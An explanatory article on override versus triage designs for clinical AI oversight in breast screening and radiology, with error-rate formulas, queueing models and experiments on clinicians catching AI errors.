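# AI that sorts cases and AI that clinicians can override: two designs for clinical oversight

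## What the two designs are

Hospitals and screening programmes use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate which patients are about to get worse and suggest diagnoses. A clinician usually stays involved, and whoever sets up the system must decide where. There are two broad designs. In an *override design*, the AI gives an output on a case, and a clinician who sees it may accept, change or reject it. In a *triage design*, the AI determines which cases get human attention, how much, or in what order.

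Breast screening illustrates the difference well because screening programmes already have fixed rules for how many people look at each image. Most of the research on triage also comes from breast screening, while the evidence on override comes mostly from simulated tasks, in which clinicians judge prepared cases. A result about one design therefore rarely applies directly to the other.

### Double reading

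In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a consensus meeting or an arbitrator settles the doubtful ones, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German version. Each woman has four images taken, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound. In Denmark, disagreements between the two readers go to a senior radiologist instead of a meeting. The senior radiologist can see both opinions and makes a third, decisive reading, according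 to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*.

Very few of these readings lead to a cancer diagnosis. For every 1,000 women in the German study, the programme made 2,000 readings, recalled about 42 women, recommended a biopsy for about 10, and found cancer in about 6.

### One mammogram, two designs

Suppose a program scores each mammogram from 1 to 10, where 10 means the highest risk of cancer, and one woman's mammogram gets a 6.

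In an override design, two radiologists each see the AI's score when they open the images, perhaps with marks on the areas that raised it. Each can agree with the score or ignore it. The mammogram gets as much human attention as it would without the AI.

In a triage design, an AI scores each mammogram before anyone opens the images, and the score determines how many people read it. The programme sets a *threshold*, the score at which a case takes a different path. For example, one programme might require a score of 10 for two readers and send mammograms with lower scores to a single radiologist. Another might close every case that scores below 7, so nobody reads the mammogram and the woman gets a letter saying her result is normal.

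Now suppose that she has a tumour and that 6 was far too low. Under override, two radiologists still have a chance to find it, and the AI's error does harm only if it sways them or they miss the tumour too. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, counts the clinician's own judgement as part of that evidence. The opposite mistake is a *wrongful override*, in which a clinician rejects a correct AI output. Under triage with one reader, only one radiologist has a chance to find the tumour. If nobody reads the image, neither automation bias nor wrongful override can occur, and the AI's error reaches the patient uncorrected.

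### Forms of override

The simplest form shows radiologists the AI output as they read. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of AI in screening programmes and found two of this kind, one Spanish and one American. Radiologists could look at scores and marks, and no score triggered anything. US regulations have a class for software like this, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR, the online edition of the federal code), which leaves diagnosis and patient management to the clinical user.

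An alert, by contrast, shows the clinician nothing until a score crosses a threshold. A program that estimates the risk of sepsis on a hospital ward might message a nurse about three patients out of a hundred. She can dismiss those messages, but she has no output to accept or reject for the other 97 patients. She may well take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

A *safety net* is an AI prompt shown only after the clinician has decided, when the AI strongly disagrees. Eisemann and colleagues studied one in Germany. The radiologist first read the mammogram without seeing the software's marks. If she called it normal and the software had scored it as highly suspicious, an alert showed her where the suspicious area was, and she had to confirm or change her decision. Among 260,739 women, this alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 cases and rejected the other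 alerts, a little over half. When the study came out, it was not yet known how many of those rejections were wrongful overrides, because missed cancers take two or three years to surface.

Delaying the AI's output protects the clinician's first judgement from automation bias, but it also means the AI gives no help in forming that judgement. In all three forms, a person still looks at every mammogram.

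### Forms of triage

All triage designs move clinician time from some cases to others while keeping the total fixed. They differ in how much time they move.

*Prioritisation* changes only the order in which clinicians see cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, created a class for such software after an application from Viz.ai. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the program notifies chosen clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting. It marks nothing on the image and removes no case from the queue. Clinicians still read every scan as usual, so a patient whose urgent scan the AI misses loses only the chance to be seen sooner. That delay can still matter, and the FDA also lists the risk that a notification about one patient may delay the reading of other patients' images. In breast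 screening, *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a service that used Mirai, a free risk model, to speed up the evaluation of the women most likely to have cancer.

*Rerouting* changes how much review a case gets. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, one radiologist read mammograms with AI scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Rerouting can also happen after the first reading. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) simulated a workflow they call "triage negatives" in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. In this workflow, the AI replaces the second reader only if it agrees with the first reader that the woman needs no recall. Otherwise, a second human reads the mammogram. The first reader never sees the AI's output.

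Rerouting cases can increase human review as well as reduce it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Any case the AI scored 10 went to the consensus conference, even if both radiologists had called it normal. The conference had 2,264 cases to discuss, while double reading alone would have sent it 1,403.

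*Rule-out* goes furthest, closing low-risk cases with no human review. In a Danish simulation by Lauritzen and colleagues, included in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, mammograms scoring below 5 were automatically reported as normal, those scoring above about 9.99 led to an automatic recall, and two radiologists read the rest. Across the review's simpler rule-out schemes, the share of mammograms that no radiologist would read ranged from 20% to 70%. All of the review's rule-out studies were simulations on past images that radiologists had already read in the usual way, so they can show which known cancers a threshold would have missed, but not how radiologists would read if they no longer saw the easy cases.

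In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, the software tagged 154,891 mammograms in the AI group as normal. Radiologists read them anyway, and 20 of the women turned out to have cancer, or about one in 7,700. Under rule-out, the programme would have told all 20 that their result was normal.

### Mixed systems, and three questions for sorting them

Few real systems use only one of the two designs. The MASAI trial, for example, put an override design inside a triage design. It used AI scores to set the number of readers, but it also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. By default, radiologists recalled women in the top 1% of risk, except for obvious false positives.

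The German system paired the safety net with a "normal" tag, which radiologists could see in their worklist before reading, on mammograms that the software scored as clearly unsuspicious. The combination is called *decision referral*, and *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* had earlier tested it on past images. The tag did not formally change who read which mammograms, but some radiologists read the tagged cases in a batch. The median reading time was 16 seconds for a tagged case and 30 seconds for one with no AI verdict. Normal images are quicker to read anyway, so the tag can't explain the whole difference. Still, a label that clinicians are free to ignore can shift their attention much as a formal triage rule does.

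Three questions are a better guide to a system's design than its product name or marketing terms: does the clinician see the AI output before making a judgement, does that output change who reviews the case, and can a case be closed without a person reviewing it?

| System | Output before judgement? | Changes who looks? | Can close without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks shown during reading | Yes | No | No |
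| Notification software in the FDA class | Only a flag of urgency | No, it changes when they look | No |
| Tag and safety net, Eisemann and colleagues | The tag, yes; the alert comes after | Not formally | No |
| AI as third reader, Lehnen and colleagues | Only before the consensus conference | Yes, it adds cases to the conference | No |
| MASAI | Yes, marks on scores of 8 to 10 | Yes, one reader or two | No |
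| "Triage negatives", de Vries and colleagues | No | Yes, it removes some second readings | No |
| Danish rule-out simulation | No | Yes | Yes |

The first column shows where automation bias is a concern, and the third shows where clinicians, however skilled, no longer have any right to override the AI.

### The measures

In a hypothetical screening programme, 10,000 women attend and 80 of them have breast cancer. The programme recalls 300 women, 60 of whom have cancer. The other 20 cancers are found later.

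*Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that screening finds, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears. The programme recalled 240 of the 9,920 women without cancer, so specificity is 9,680 out of 9,920, or about 97.6%. The *recall rate* is the share of screened people called back for further tests, here 3%. The 20 late cases are *interval cancers*, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the last round.

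Interval cancers matter here because they show what a screening programme missed. Studies that don't wait for them overestimate sensitivity. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, double reading found 105 of 115 cancers, or 91%, but the 115 included only cancers that the radiologists or the AI had caught. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 74% for ordinary double reading after two years of follow-up in MASAI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study with 39 months of follow-up, reports 44% for the first reader alone. One reader will miss more cancers than two, and the programmes differ, but part of the spread comes from the length of follow-up.

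*Reading workload* usually means the number of human readings. Double reading of 10,000 mammograms takes 20,000 readings. If the AI sends 9,000 of them to one reader and 1,000 to two, the total is 11,000, a saving of 45%. If it closes 5,000 and sends the other 5,000 to two readers, the total is 10,000, a saving of 50%. The savings are similar, but in the second case nobody has looked at half of the women's images. Consensus meetings also add to the workload. De Vries and colleagues put the saving from their main workflow at 31% if one person settles each doubtful case, and 19% if three do.

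An *effect size* is the measured difference between a new method and the old one, such as a ratio of detection rates. Trials of AI often test for *non-inferiority* rather than improvement, which means showing that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. With 20 interval cancers under the old method and a margin of 20%, the trial succeeds only if the whole range of statistical uncertainty for the new method stays below 24. Margins and outcomes differ between studies, so "non-inferior" can mean quite different things. MASAI used a 20% margin for interval cancers, Eisemann and colleagues used 10% for cancer detection, and the British study used 5% for sensitivity and specificity.

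Averaging effect sizes from different designs does not work well. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled three prospective studies. AI triaged cases in one, replaced a reader in another and assisted single readers in the third. The combined detection ratio was 1.13, with an uncertainty range from 0.83 to 1.55. The review advises against using this figure because the studies addressed different questions.

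### Why people favour one or the other

The argument for override is that it keeps a named clinician in charge of every decision. That clinician is qualified to answer for the result and often has information about the patient that the software lacks. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, set out the European Society of Breast Imaging's position that radiologists may always overrule AI findings and need not explain why in the report. Their reason was that nobody had yet shown better long-term outcomes with AI. However, clinicians may be unable to use this right in practice. According to a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they also need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Time is the hardest of these to secure for a radiologist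 with hundreds of mammograms to read in a week.

Triage is a response to that shortage. If 994 women in every 1,000 have no cancer, reading each of their mammograms a second time takes hours that could go to the doubtful ones, where another look is most likely to change the result. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper on general-purpose medical AI, extends this idea to accepting the AI's output where it will predictably succeed, rejecting it where it will predictably fail, and reserving human review for the borderline cases. This only works if someone can tell in advance which cases are which, and a tumour with a confidently low score looks just like an easy case.

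Some members of the public see merit in both arguments. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, one participant worried about a system that made decisions with no human overseeing it, then added, "but that is the point of having the system, not so?"

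## What mathematical models predict

Simple mathematics can show when an override or triage design should help and when it should do harm. The predictions depend on quantities such as the share of AI errors that clinicians catch. Most of the worked examples below use invented values for these quantities, so they show only how a design behaves under given conditions. Finding out which conditions are realistic requires experiments and trials.

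### When an override helps

Suppose an AI answers yes or no on every case, and a clinician sees each answer and may reverse it. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the clinician catches, and *w* the rate of wrongful override, meaning the share of the AI's correct answers that she reverses. The errors she misses make up e(1 − d) of all cases. The correct answers she reverses make up another (1 − e)w. Together:

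> final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

Without the clinician, the AI's error rate is e. If she corrects a fraction d of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction w of its right ones, she improves on the AI only if ed is greater than (1 − e)w, meaning she corrects more answers than she spoils.

If an AI is wrong on 5% of cases, and a clinician catches 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 3% of its correct answers, the combined error rate is 5.85%, which is worse than the AI alone. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 50 errors, of which the clinician catches 20 and misses 30. The clinician also wrongly overrides an average of 28.5 of the 950 correct answers, which brings the total to 58.5 errors. Overriding adds more errors than it removes because the AI's correct answers outnumber its errors 19 to 1.

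Final error rates for the same AI, with other values of d and w, are as follows:

| Share of AI errors caught (d) | w = 0% | w = 1% | w = 3% | w = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.00% | 4.95% | 6.85% | 8.75% |
| 40% | 3.00% | 3.95% | 5.85% | 7.75% |
| 60% | 2.00% | 2.95% | 4.85% | 6.75% |
| 80% | 1.00% | 1.95% | 3.85% | 5.75% |

A clinician who wrongly overrides 5% of this AI's correct answers lowers overall accuracy, even if she catches 80% of its errors. Cutting wrongful overrides from 3% to 1% of correct answers improves accuracy as much as raising the share of errors caught from 40% to 78%.

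The condition can also be written as d/w > (1 − e)/e. If the AI errs on 5% of cases, the clinician must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, but the clinician in the example is only about 13 times as likely. If the AI errs on 1% of cases, the ratio must exceed 99. The clinician therefore has to be more discerning when the AI is more accurate. If d and w stay at 40% and 3%, review stops helping once the AI's error rate falls below about 7%.

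The formula compares a clinician using AI with the AI alone. If the same clinician would err on 10% of cases without AI, an error rate of 5.85% with it is still a large improvement for her patients. The formula also counts all errors equally. If the 20 errors she caught were missed cancers and the 28.5 she added were healthy women called back for a test, many programmes would gladly accept the trade. However, the formula overstates the benefit of override when a diagnosis has many possible answers, because a clinician can rightly reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one.

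Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, cite experiments in which people were poor at judging when to overrule an algorithm. They also write that people assisted by an algorithm typically do worse than the algorithm alone. If people are bad at judging which outputs to reject, one response is to choose in advance which cases to leave to them.

### Dividing the cases

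Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat that choice as an optimisation problem. A planner has a set of cases and a fixed budget of clinician effort, which can be counted in readings. The planner puts some cases in a group S, where the AI decides alone, and the rest in a group T, where clinicians decide. For a case x, g(x) is the AI's expected error, and f(x, k) is the clinicians' expected error if they give the case k readings. The planner tries to minimise

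> the sum of g(x) over all cases in S + the sum of f(x, k) over all cases in T

without spending more readings than the budget allows. Giving every case to the AI and giving every case to clinicians are both possible solutions, but they are only the two extremes. Anywhere in between, each case that the AI closes frees readings for the others.

Solving the problem exactly would require knowing f and g for every case and every amount of effort, so Raghu and colleagues use a shortcut. They fix the share of cases that the AI will close and spread the human readings evenly over the rest. With 1,000 readings for 1,000 cases, for example, closing 500 leaves two readings for each of the others. They then give each case a *triage score*, f minus g, and the AI takes the cases with the highest scores. If two readers would err on an image 6% of the time and the AI 1% of the time, the image's score is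 5 percentage points. The score measures the AI's advantage over clinicians, so a case that is hard for everyone can still go to the AI if clinicians would do even worse. The researchers repeat this process for other shares to find which gives the fewest errors.

The test used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The task was to decide whether a patient needed a specialist. Several doctors had graded each test image separately, and a group of doctors had then discussed it and agreed on a grade, which counted as the correct answer. Two small neural networks predicted which images the doctors would disagree on and which ones the diagnostic model would get wrong.

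Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone about 4%. Dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. This helped because doctors were less likely than the algorithm to err on about 5% of the images, and because with fewer images to grade, they could grade each one more times. When Raghu and colleagues sorted the images by the true difference in error instead of the predicted one, the results were much better still. They concluded that improving the sorting might now help more than slightly improving the diagnosis.

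They also looked for images on which the algorithm made no mistakes. Using the algorithm's own uncertainty, they could pick out an error-free group containing 35% of the images, and adding the two extra networks raised this to 44%. This matters to anyone who considers an AI's error much worse than a doctor's, because an error-free group stays safe to automate however heavily one weighs AI errors. But an algorithm that makes no errors on 500 test images could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.6%. That would not be reassuring in a screening programme where only about 0.6% of women have cancer.

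Dividing cases between the AI and clinicians works only if the AI's errors cluster in cases that someone can identify beforehand. In the earlier example, the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Suppose it closes the 600 cases it is surest about, and clinicians decide the other 400 with an error rate of 8%, which adds 32 errors. If only 5 of the AI's 50 errors are among the 600, the total is 37, or 3.7%. If its errors are spread evenly, 30 are among the 600, and the total is 62, which is worse than both the AI alone and the override example.

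### Learning to defer

Raghu and colleagues added a sorting step to a finished diagnostic model. Learning to defer instead trains a model both to make the diagnosis and to decide when to pass a case to a person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) for this approach.

The objective function resembles the planner's problem. Let h(x) be the AI's answer on case x, m the clinician's answer and y the truth. Let r(x) be 1 if the system passes the case to the clinician and 0 if it keeps it. "Loss" is a number that grows with the seriousness of an error. Training looks for the h and r that minimise the average of

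> (1 − r(x)) × loss(h(x), y) + r(x) × loss(m, y)

In each case, one of the two terms is zero, so the system's loss includes only the errors of whoever decides. The best rule is to defer whenever the clinician's expected loss is lower than the AI's. The AI's mistakes on deferred cases don't add to this loss, so training can concentrate on the cases the AI will keep, and the model may look mediocre when tested on all cases.

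This objective does not limit how many cases reach the clinician, but a hospital can add a penalty for her time to the second term. If the AI would err on a type of case 4% of the time and the clinician 3%, the basic rule sends those cases to the clinician. With a penalty equivalent to 2 percentage points of error, the AI handles them instead, because the clinician's 1-point advantage is smaller than the penalty.

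Amin and colleagues point out that in these methods, the clinician receives the case without any information from the AI, and her way of deciding is fixed from the start. The methods therefore can't show what happens when she sees the AI's output and changes her mind.

### Whether to show the output

For each case, a system designer can automate the decision, delegate it to a clinician who doesn't see the AI's output, or delegate it and disclose the output. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studies this choice. According to Amin and colleagues, the paper avoids modelling how people reason by assuming that a person's chance of classifying a case correctly depends only on how probable the condition is given the AI's signal.

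Under that assumption, the designer mainly needs to measure how accurate clinicians are at each level of AI probability. Suppose the AI puts the probability of disease at 97% and its probabilities are reliable, so acting on its answer is right 97% of the time. If clinicians who see that figure are right in only 94% of such cases, the designer should automate those cases. Where the AI's probability is 60% and clinicians are right 80% of the time, a clinician should decide. The designer can then compare clinicians' accuracy with and without the AI's probability to decide whether to show it.

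This is attractive because a hospital could measure accuracy without a theory of psychology. But the assumption usually fails when the person and the AI have overlapping evidence, as Agarwal and his co-authors acknowledge. A radiologist and an AI reading the same mammogram are one example.

Noti and Chen tested selective disclosure directly, although with lay people and outside medicine. They recruited 1,096 people online, and each predicted how likely 50 criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. Participants first made their own prediction. In one group, a trained policy then showed them an algorithm's estimate only when it was likely to be more accurate than theirs. Another group always saw the estimate, and a third never did.

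The policy was right about when to advise 74% of the time, compared with 42% for advising every time. Selective advice improved participants' scores, but only slightly more than constant advice did. On a scale where 1 is perfect and larger errors lower the score disproportionately, participants averaged 0.781 with selective advice, 0.770 with constant advice and 0.719 with none. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

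Acceptance of the advice changed much more, from 31% when it was constant to 74% when it was selective. In another group, which saw advice at random moments, acceptance was 68%, so the rarity of the advice may have mattered more than its timing. With selective advice, participants wrongly rated 51% of the defendants who broke their terms as low risk, compared with 42% under constant advice, though they wrongly rated fewer defendants as high risk. In medicine, missing a disease is often the worse error, so a better average score wouldn't be enough to recommend selective advice.

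The German safety net described earlier is the clinical system most like this design, because radiologists there also judged the image before an alert could appear.

### How correct information can make decisions worse

More information can't make a perfect reasoner worse off, because she can always ignore it. Amin and colleagues study what happens when a person commits *correlation neglect*, the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence.

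In one of their numerical examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a clinician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5% probability of disease. If both flag the same patient and their evidence is independent, the probability is 83.1%. If both are reacting to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the AI's flag adds nothing to the clinician's and the probability remains 6.5%, but a clinician who treats the AI as a second opinion would mistakenly put it at 83.1%.

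The general model has the clinician and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity, such as how severe a disease is, by averaging pieces of evidence. *Precision* measures how much information a source carries. Let P be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, H that of the clinician's evidence and A that of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the clinician already has. The expected squared error is 1/(P + H) for the clinician alone and 1/(P + A) for the AI alone. For a clinician who sees the AI's output and neglects the overlap, it is

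> 1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A

The second part of the formula is the penalty for overlap. If λ is below one half, the advice always helps, even if the AI is weak. If λ is above one half, the advice helps only when A is greater than (P + H)(2λ − 1), and a weaker AI makes the clinician worse.

For instance, when P and H are both 1 and the overlap is 0.7, the clinician alone has an expected error of 0.5. Advice from an AI with a precision of 0.5 raises that error to 0.512. Advice from an AI with a precision of 1 lowers it to 0.489, which is also below the AI's own error of 0.5. Once the AI's precision passes about 1.06, the AI alone does better than the clinician with its help. If the overlap were above 0.75, the pair would not do better than both of its members at any level of AI precision.

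In this model, advice can raise the clinician's expected error by at most one eighth, and it reaches that limit only if the overlap is complete. Larger losses would need another cause, such as automation bias, which the model leaves out. The model is mainly useful for showing where advice is least likely to help. A program that reads the same image as the radiologist has a high overlap, while one that searches years of records she has no time to open has a low one. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what clinicians miss.

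They also conclude that automation eventually performs better if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. That conclusion depends heavily on the second condition. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models a doctor who learns. An algorithm chooses which test results she should consider, and she interprets them according to her own beliefs, which improve with practice.

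In one example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in predicting a patient's risk, but the doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Her expected error is the sum of the squared mistakes in her weights for the tests she sees and the squared true weights of the tests she doesn't see. Her error is 0.14 if she sees no tests and 0.2525 if she sees all three. The best choice for a single patient is to hide the most informative test, because she greatly overestimates its weight, and show her the other two, which reduces her error to 0.0925.

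The best choice can change over time. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. Showing all three tests produces a loss of 0.2525 for the first patient and none afterwards. Hiding the first test produces a loss of at least 0.09 for every patient, because she never learns to use it. From the third patient on, showing everything has the lower total loss. The first patient still fares worse, and Noti and colleagues accept that an emergency may call for working with what the doctor already understands. Their example also depends on her finding out whether she was right, which can take years in cancer screening.

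### Prioritisation as a queue

Prioritisation changes only how long patients wait, so the right way to model it is with *queueing theory*, the mathematics of waiting lines. FDA researchers have applied this to triage software in two papers. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a flagged scan interrupts whatever the radiologist is reading. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) also models radiologists who finish their current scan first. The following example makes this more cautious assumption.

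One radiologist reads scans that arrive at random, and each takes 10 minutes on average, with many short reads and a few long ones. *Load* is the share of her time that the reading takes up. If she reads scans in order of arrival, the mean wait is

> 10 minutes × load / (1 − load)

The wait rises from 10 minutes at 50% load to 90 minutes at 90% load, because a nearly full schedule leaves little spare time to clear a backlog.

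Now an AI flags 10% of the scans, and the radiologist always takes a flagged scan next. A flagged scan waits only for the scan in hand and any flagged scans ahead of it:

> flagged wait = 10 minutes × load / (1 − load from flagged scans)

At 90% load, flagged scans take up 9% of her time, so the wait is 9/0.91, or 9.9 minutes. Every other scan waits for the whole queue ahead of it, plus any flagged scans that arrive in the meantime:

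> unflagged wait = flagged wait / (1 − load)

Urgent scans that the AI flags wait a mean of 9.9 minutes, and those it misses wait 98.9 minutes. Every AI misses some urgent scans, so the mean wait for all urgent patients is an average of the two, weighted by the AI's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 90%, it is 0.9 × 9.9 + 0.1 × 98.9, or about 19 minutes. Thompson and colleagues weight the two waits in the same way.

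| Load | Everyone, without AI | Flagged | Not flagged | Urgent patients on average, 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 min | 5.3 min | 10.5 min | 5.8 min |
| 80% | 40 min | 8.7 min | 43.5 min | 12.2 min |
| 90% | 90 min | 9.9 min | 98.9 min | 18.8 min |

The same software saves urgent patients about 71 minutes on average in the busiest of these departments and about 4 in the quietest. A trial that found no benefit in a department with short queues would therefore be weak evidence about the benefit in a crowded one, and vice versa.

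In the busiest department, the 10% of urgent patients that the AI misses account for more than half of the 19-minute average wait. They wait about 99 minutes, compared with 90 before the hospital installed the software. If sensitivity drops to 80%, the average wait for urgent patients rises to about 28 minutes.

Reading flagged scans first doesn't change the mean wait across all patients. At 90% load, the one patient in ten who is flagged waits about 80 minutes less, and the other nine each wait about 9 minutes longer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who is flagged. If the AI had to flag 30% of scans to reach the same sensitivity, urgent patients would wait 23 minutes on average, including those it missed, who would wait 123 minutes. If it flagged every scan, they would all be read in order of arrival again.

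Flagged patients wait even less if their scans can interrupt a read in progress. Thompson and colleagues assumed an 80% load, 10-minute reads, a disease in 10% of patients, and an AI with 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity. Under these assumptions, AI shortened the 40-minute mean wait for patients with the disease by about 36 minutes. The saving was smaller with two radiologists on duty, and hardly changed when half of all scans were emergencies that went ahead of everything else.

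Thompson and colleagues also estimated how the time saved would affect patients. Earlier stroke research had found that for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment began, 3.9% of patients ended up with less disability. Assuming that the benefit grows in proportion to the time saved, they calculated that saving 36 minutes would help about 9% of patients. This also assumes that every minute saved in the reading queue brings treatment forward by a minute, which won't hold if the patient then waits for a transfer or a surgical team.

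The patients who wait longer may also need urgent care. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a department where some patients had a blocked major artery in the brain and others had bleeding around the brain, with software that looked only for the blocked artery. Scans took 30 minutes to read, and the load was 80%. The researchers set the software's accuracy to the average of 12 FDA-cleared products, then varied how readily it flagged scans.

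At the setting that saved the most time for patients with a blocked artery, patients with bleeding waited up to about 15 minutes longer than they would have without the software. When the software flagged more scans than that, the delay for bleeding grew to about 50 minutes and the time saved for blocked arteries shrank. When software for other conditions was added, ranking the flags by urgency generally saved more time for the most urgent condition but lengthened delays for patients with other time-sensitive conditions.

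### What the models assume

Nearly all of these results require knowing how often the AI and the clinicians are wrong, and the division models require knowing this for each case. A hospital can estimate these error rates from past patients, but the estimates may not hold for a new scanner or a different population. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to spread a budget of human checks over many tasks when nobody knows in advance where the AI is unreliable. If this were known, the ideal number of checks on a task would be proportional to the square root of importance × difficulty / cost, where difficulty means the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions do not explain. The paper's method updates its estimate of each task's difficulty as checks are made and uses these estimates to allocate later checks.

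One test of the method used a survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents. Although the most difficult question was about ten times as difficult as the easiest, the method saved at most 4.5% of the human answers needed to reach the same accuracy by spreading them evenly across questions. In an artificial data set, the saving reached 22.7%. The method would be harder to use in medicine because errors can take much longer to discover. A survey provides the correct answer as soon as a person responds, but when an AI closes a mammogram that nobody reads, its error may surface two years later as an interval cancer. A screening programme would therefore have to keep checking a sample of the closed cases to learn at a useful speed.

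Models that divide cases between AI and clinicians also assume that clinicians stay equally accurate when the mix of cases changes. Raghu and colleagues calculated the doctors' error rate from existing grades, so no doctor in their study read only the images the algorithm had left over. Suppose 10,000 mammograms include 60 cancers, and an AI closes 5,000 of them, including one with cancer. The share with cancer then rises from 0.6% to about 1.2% in the remaining pile. Radiologists might look harder because cancer is more common, or they might tire sooner without easy images in between.

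The queueing models also assume that AI doesn't change how long a read takes. In the German screening study, however, radiologists read mammograms tagged "normal" faster, possibly in part because of the tag. Faster reading would lower the load and shorten every wait in the table, but it might also reduce accuracy.

The override formula treats d and w as constants, but a clinician who rarely sees the AI fail may stop looking for failures. Suppose a new version cuts the AI's error rate from 5% to 2.5%, and the clinician's catch rate falls from 40% to 20% as she comes to trust it, while she still wrongly overrides 3% of correct answers. The final error rate then falls from 5.85% to about 4.9%, a drop of less than 1 percentage point, although the AI's own error rate fell by 2.5 points.

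## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

The override models depend on the share of an AI's errors that clinicians catch and the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override. Hospitals seldom know either share, because nobody can tell which outputs are wrong when clinicians use them. Researchers can measure both in a laboratory by picking cases with known answers, identifying or choosing which ones the AI gets wrong, and recording what clinicians do.

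They also control how often the AI fails. They usually make it fail far more often than a hospital would accept, because an experiment with one error in a thousand cases would need a huge number of cases. In the experiments below, the AI was wrong in 5% to 100% of cases, and people may treat a tool that fails constantly quite differently from one that almost never does.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

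*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews how AI affects physicians' diagnoses and includes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a category presented as an AI's suggestion, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and the very experienced ones about 46%.

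Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Older studies of simpler software had similar results. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites 2004 work by Alberdi and colleagues, in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33% to 48% of cases. It also cites a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues, in which physicians read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) more accurately with correct advice than with no advice, but far less accurately when the advice was wrong.

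An AI can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez reviews an eye-tracking study of mammogram readers alongside the Dratsch experiment, and reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. A missed cancer is probably harder to catch than a false mark, because a false mark gives the radiologist a specific spot to inspect and dismiss. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm from wrong outputs suggestive rather than conclusive, because it comes from single studies and simulated reading sessions.

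### An AI that gets worse

Real AI systems can become less reliable, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians could cope with this by asking 48 of them to classify heart sounds with the help of an AI that malfunctioned more and more during the session. According to Neely's commentary on the experiment, *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), the AI's reliability fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

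In the last block, the AI was always wrong, and the physicians were right more than half the time by rejecting its answer. But their accuracy kept falling with the AI's, even once they were better at the task than it was.

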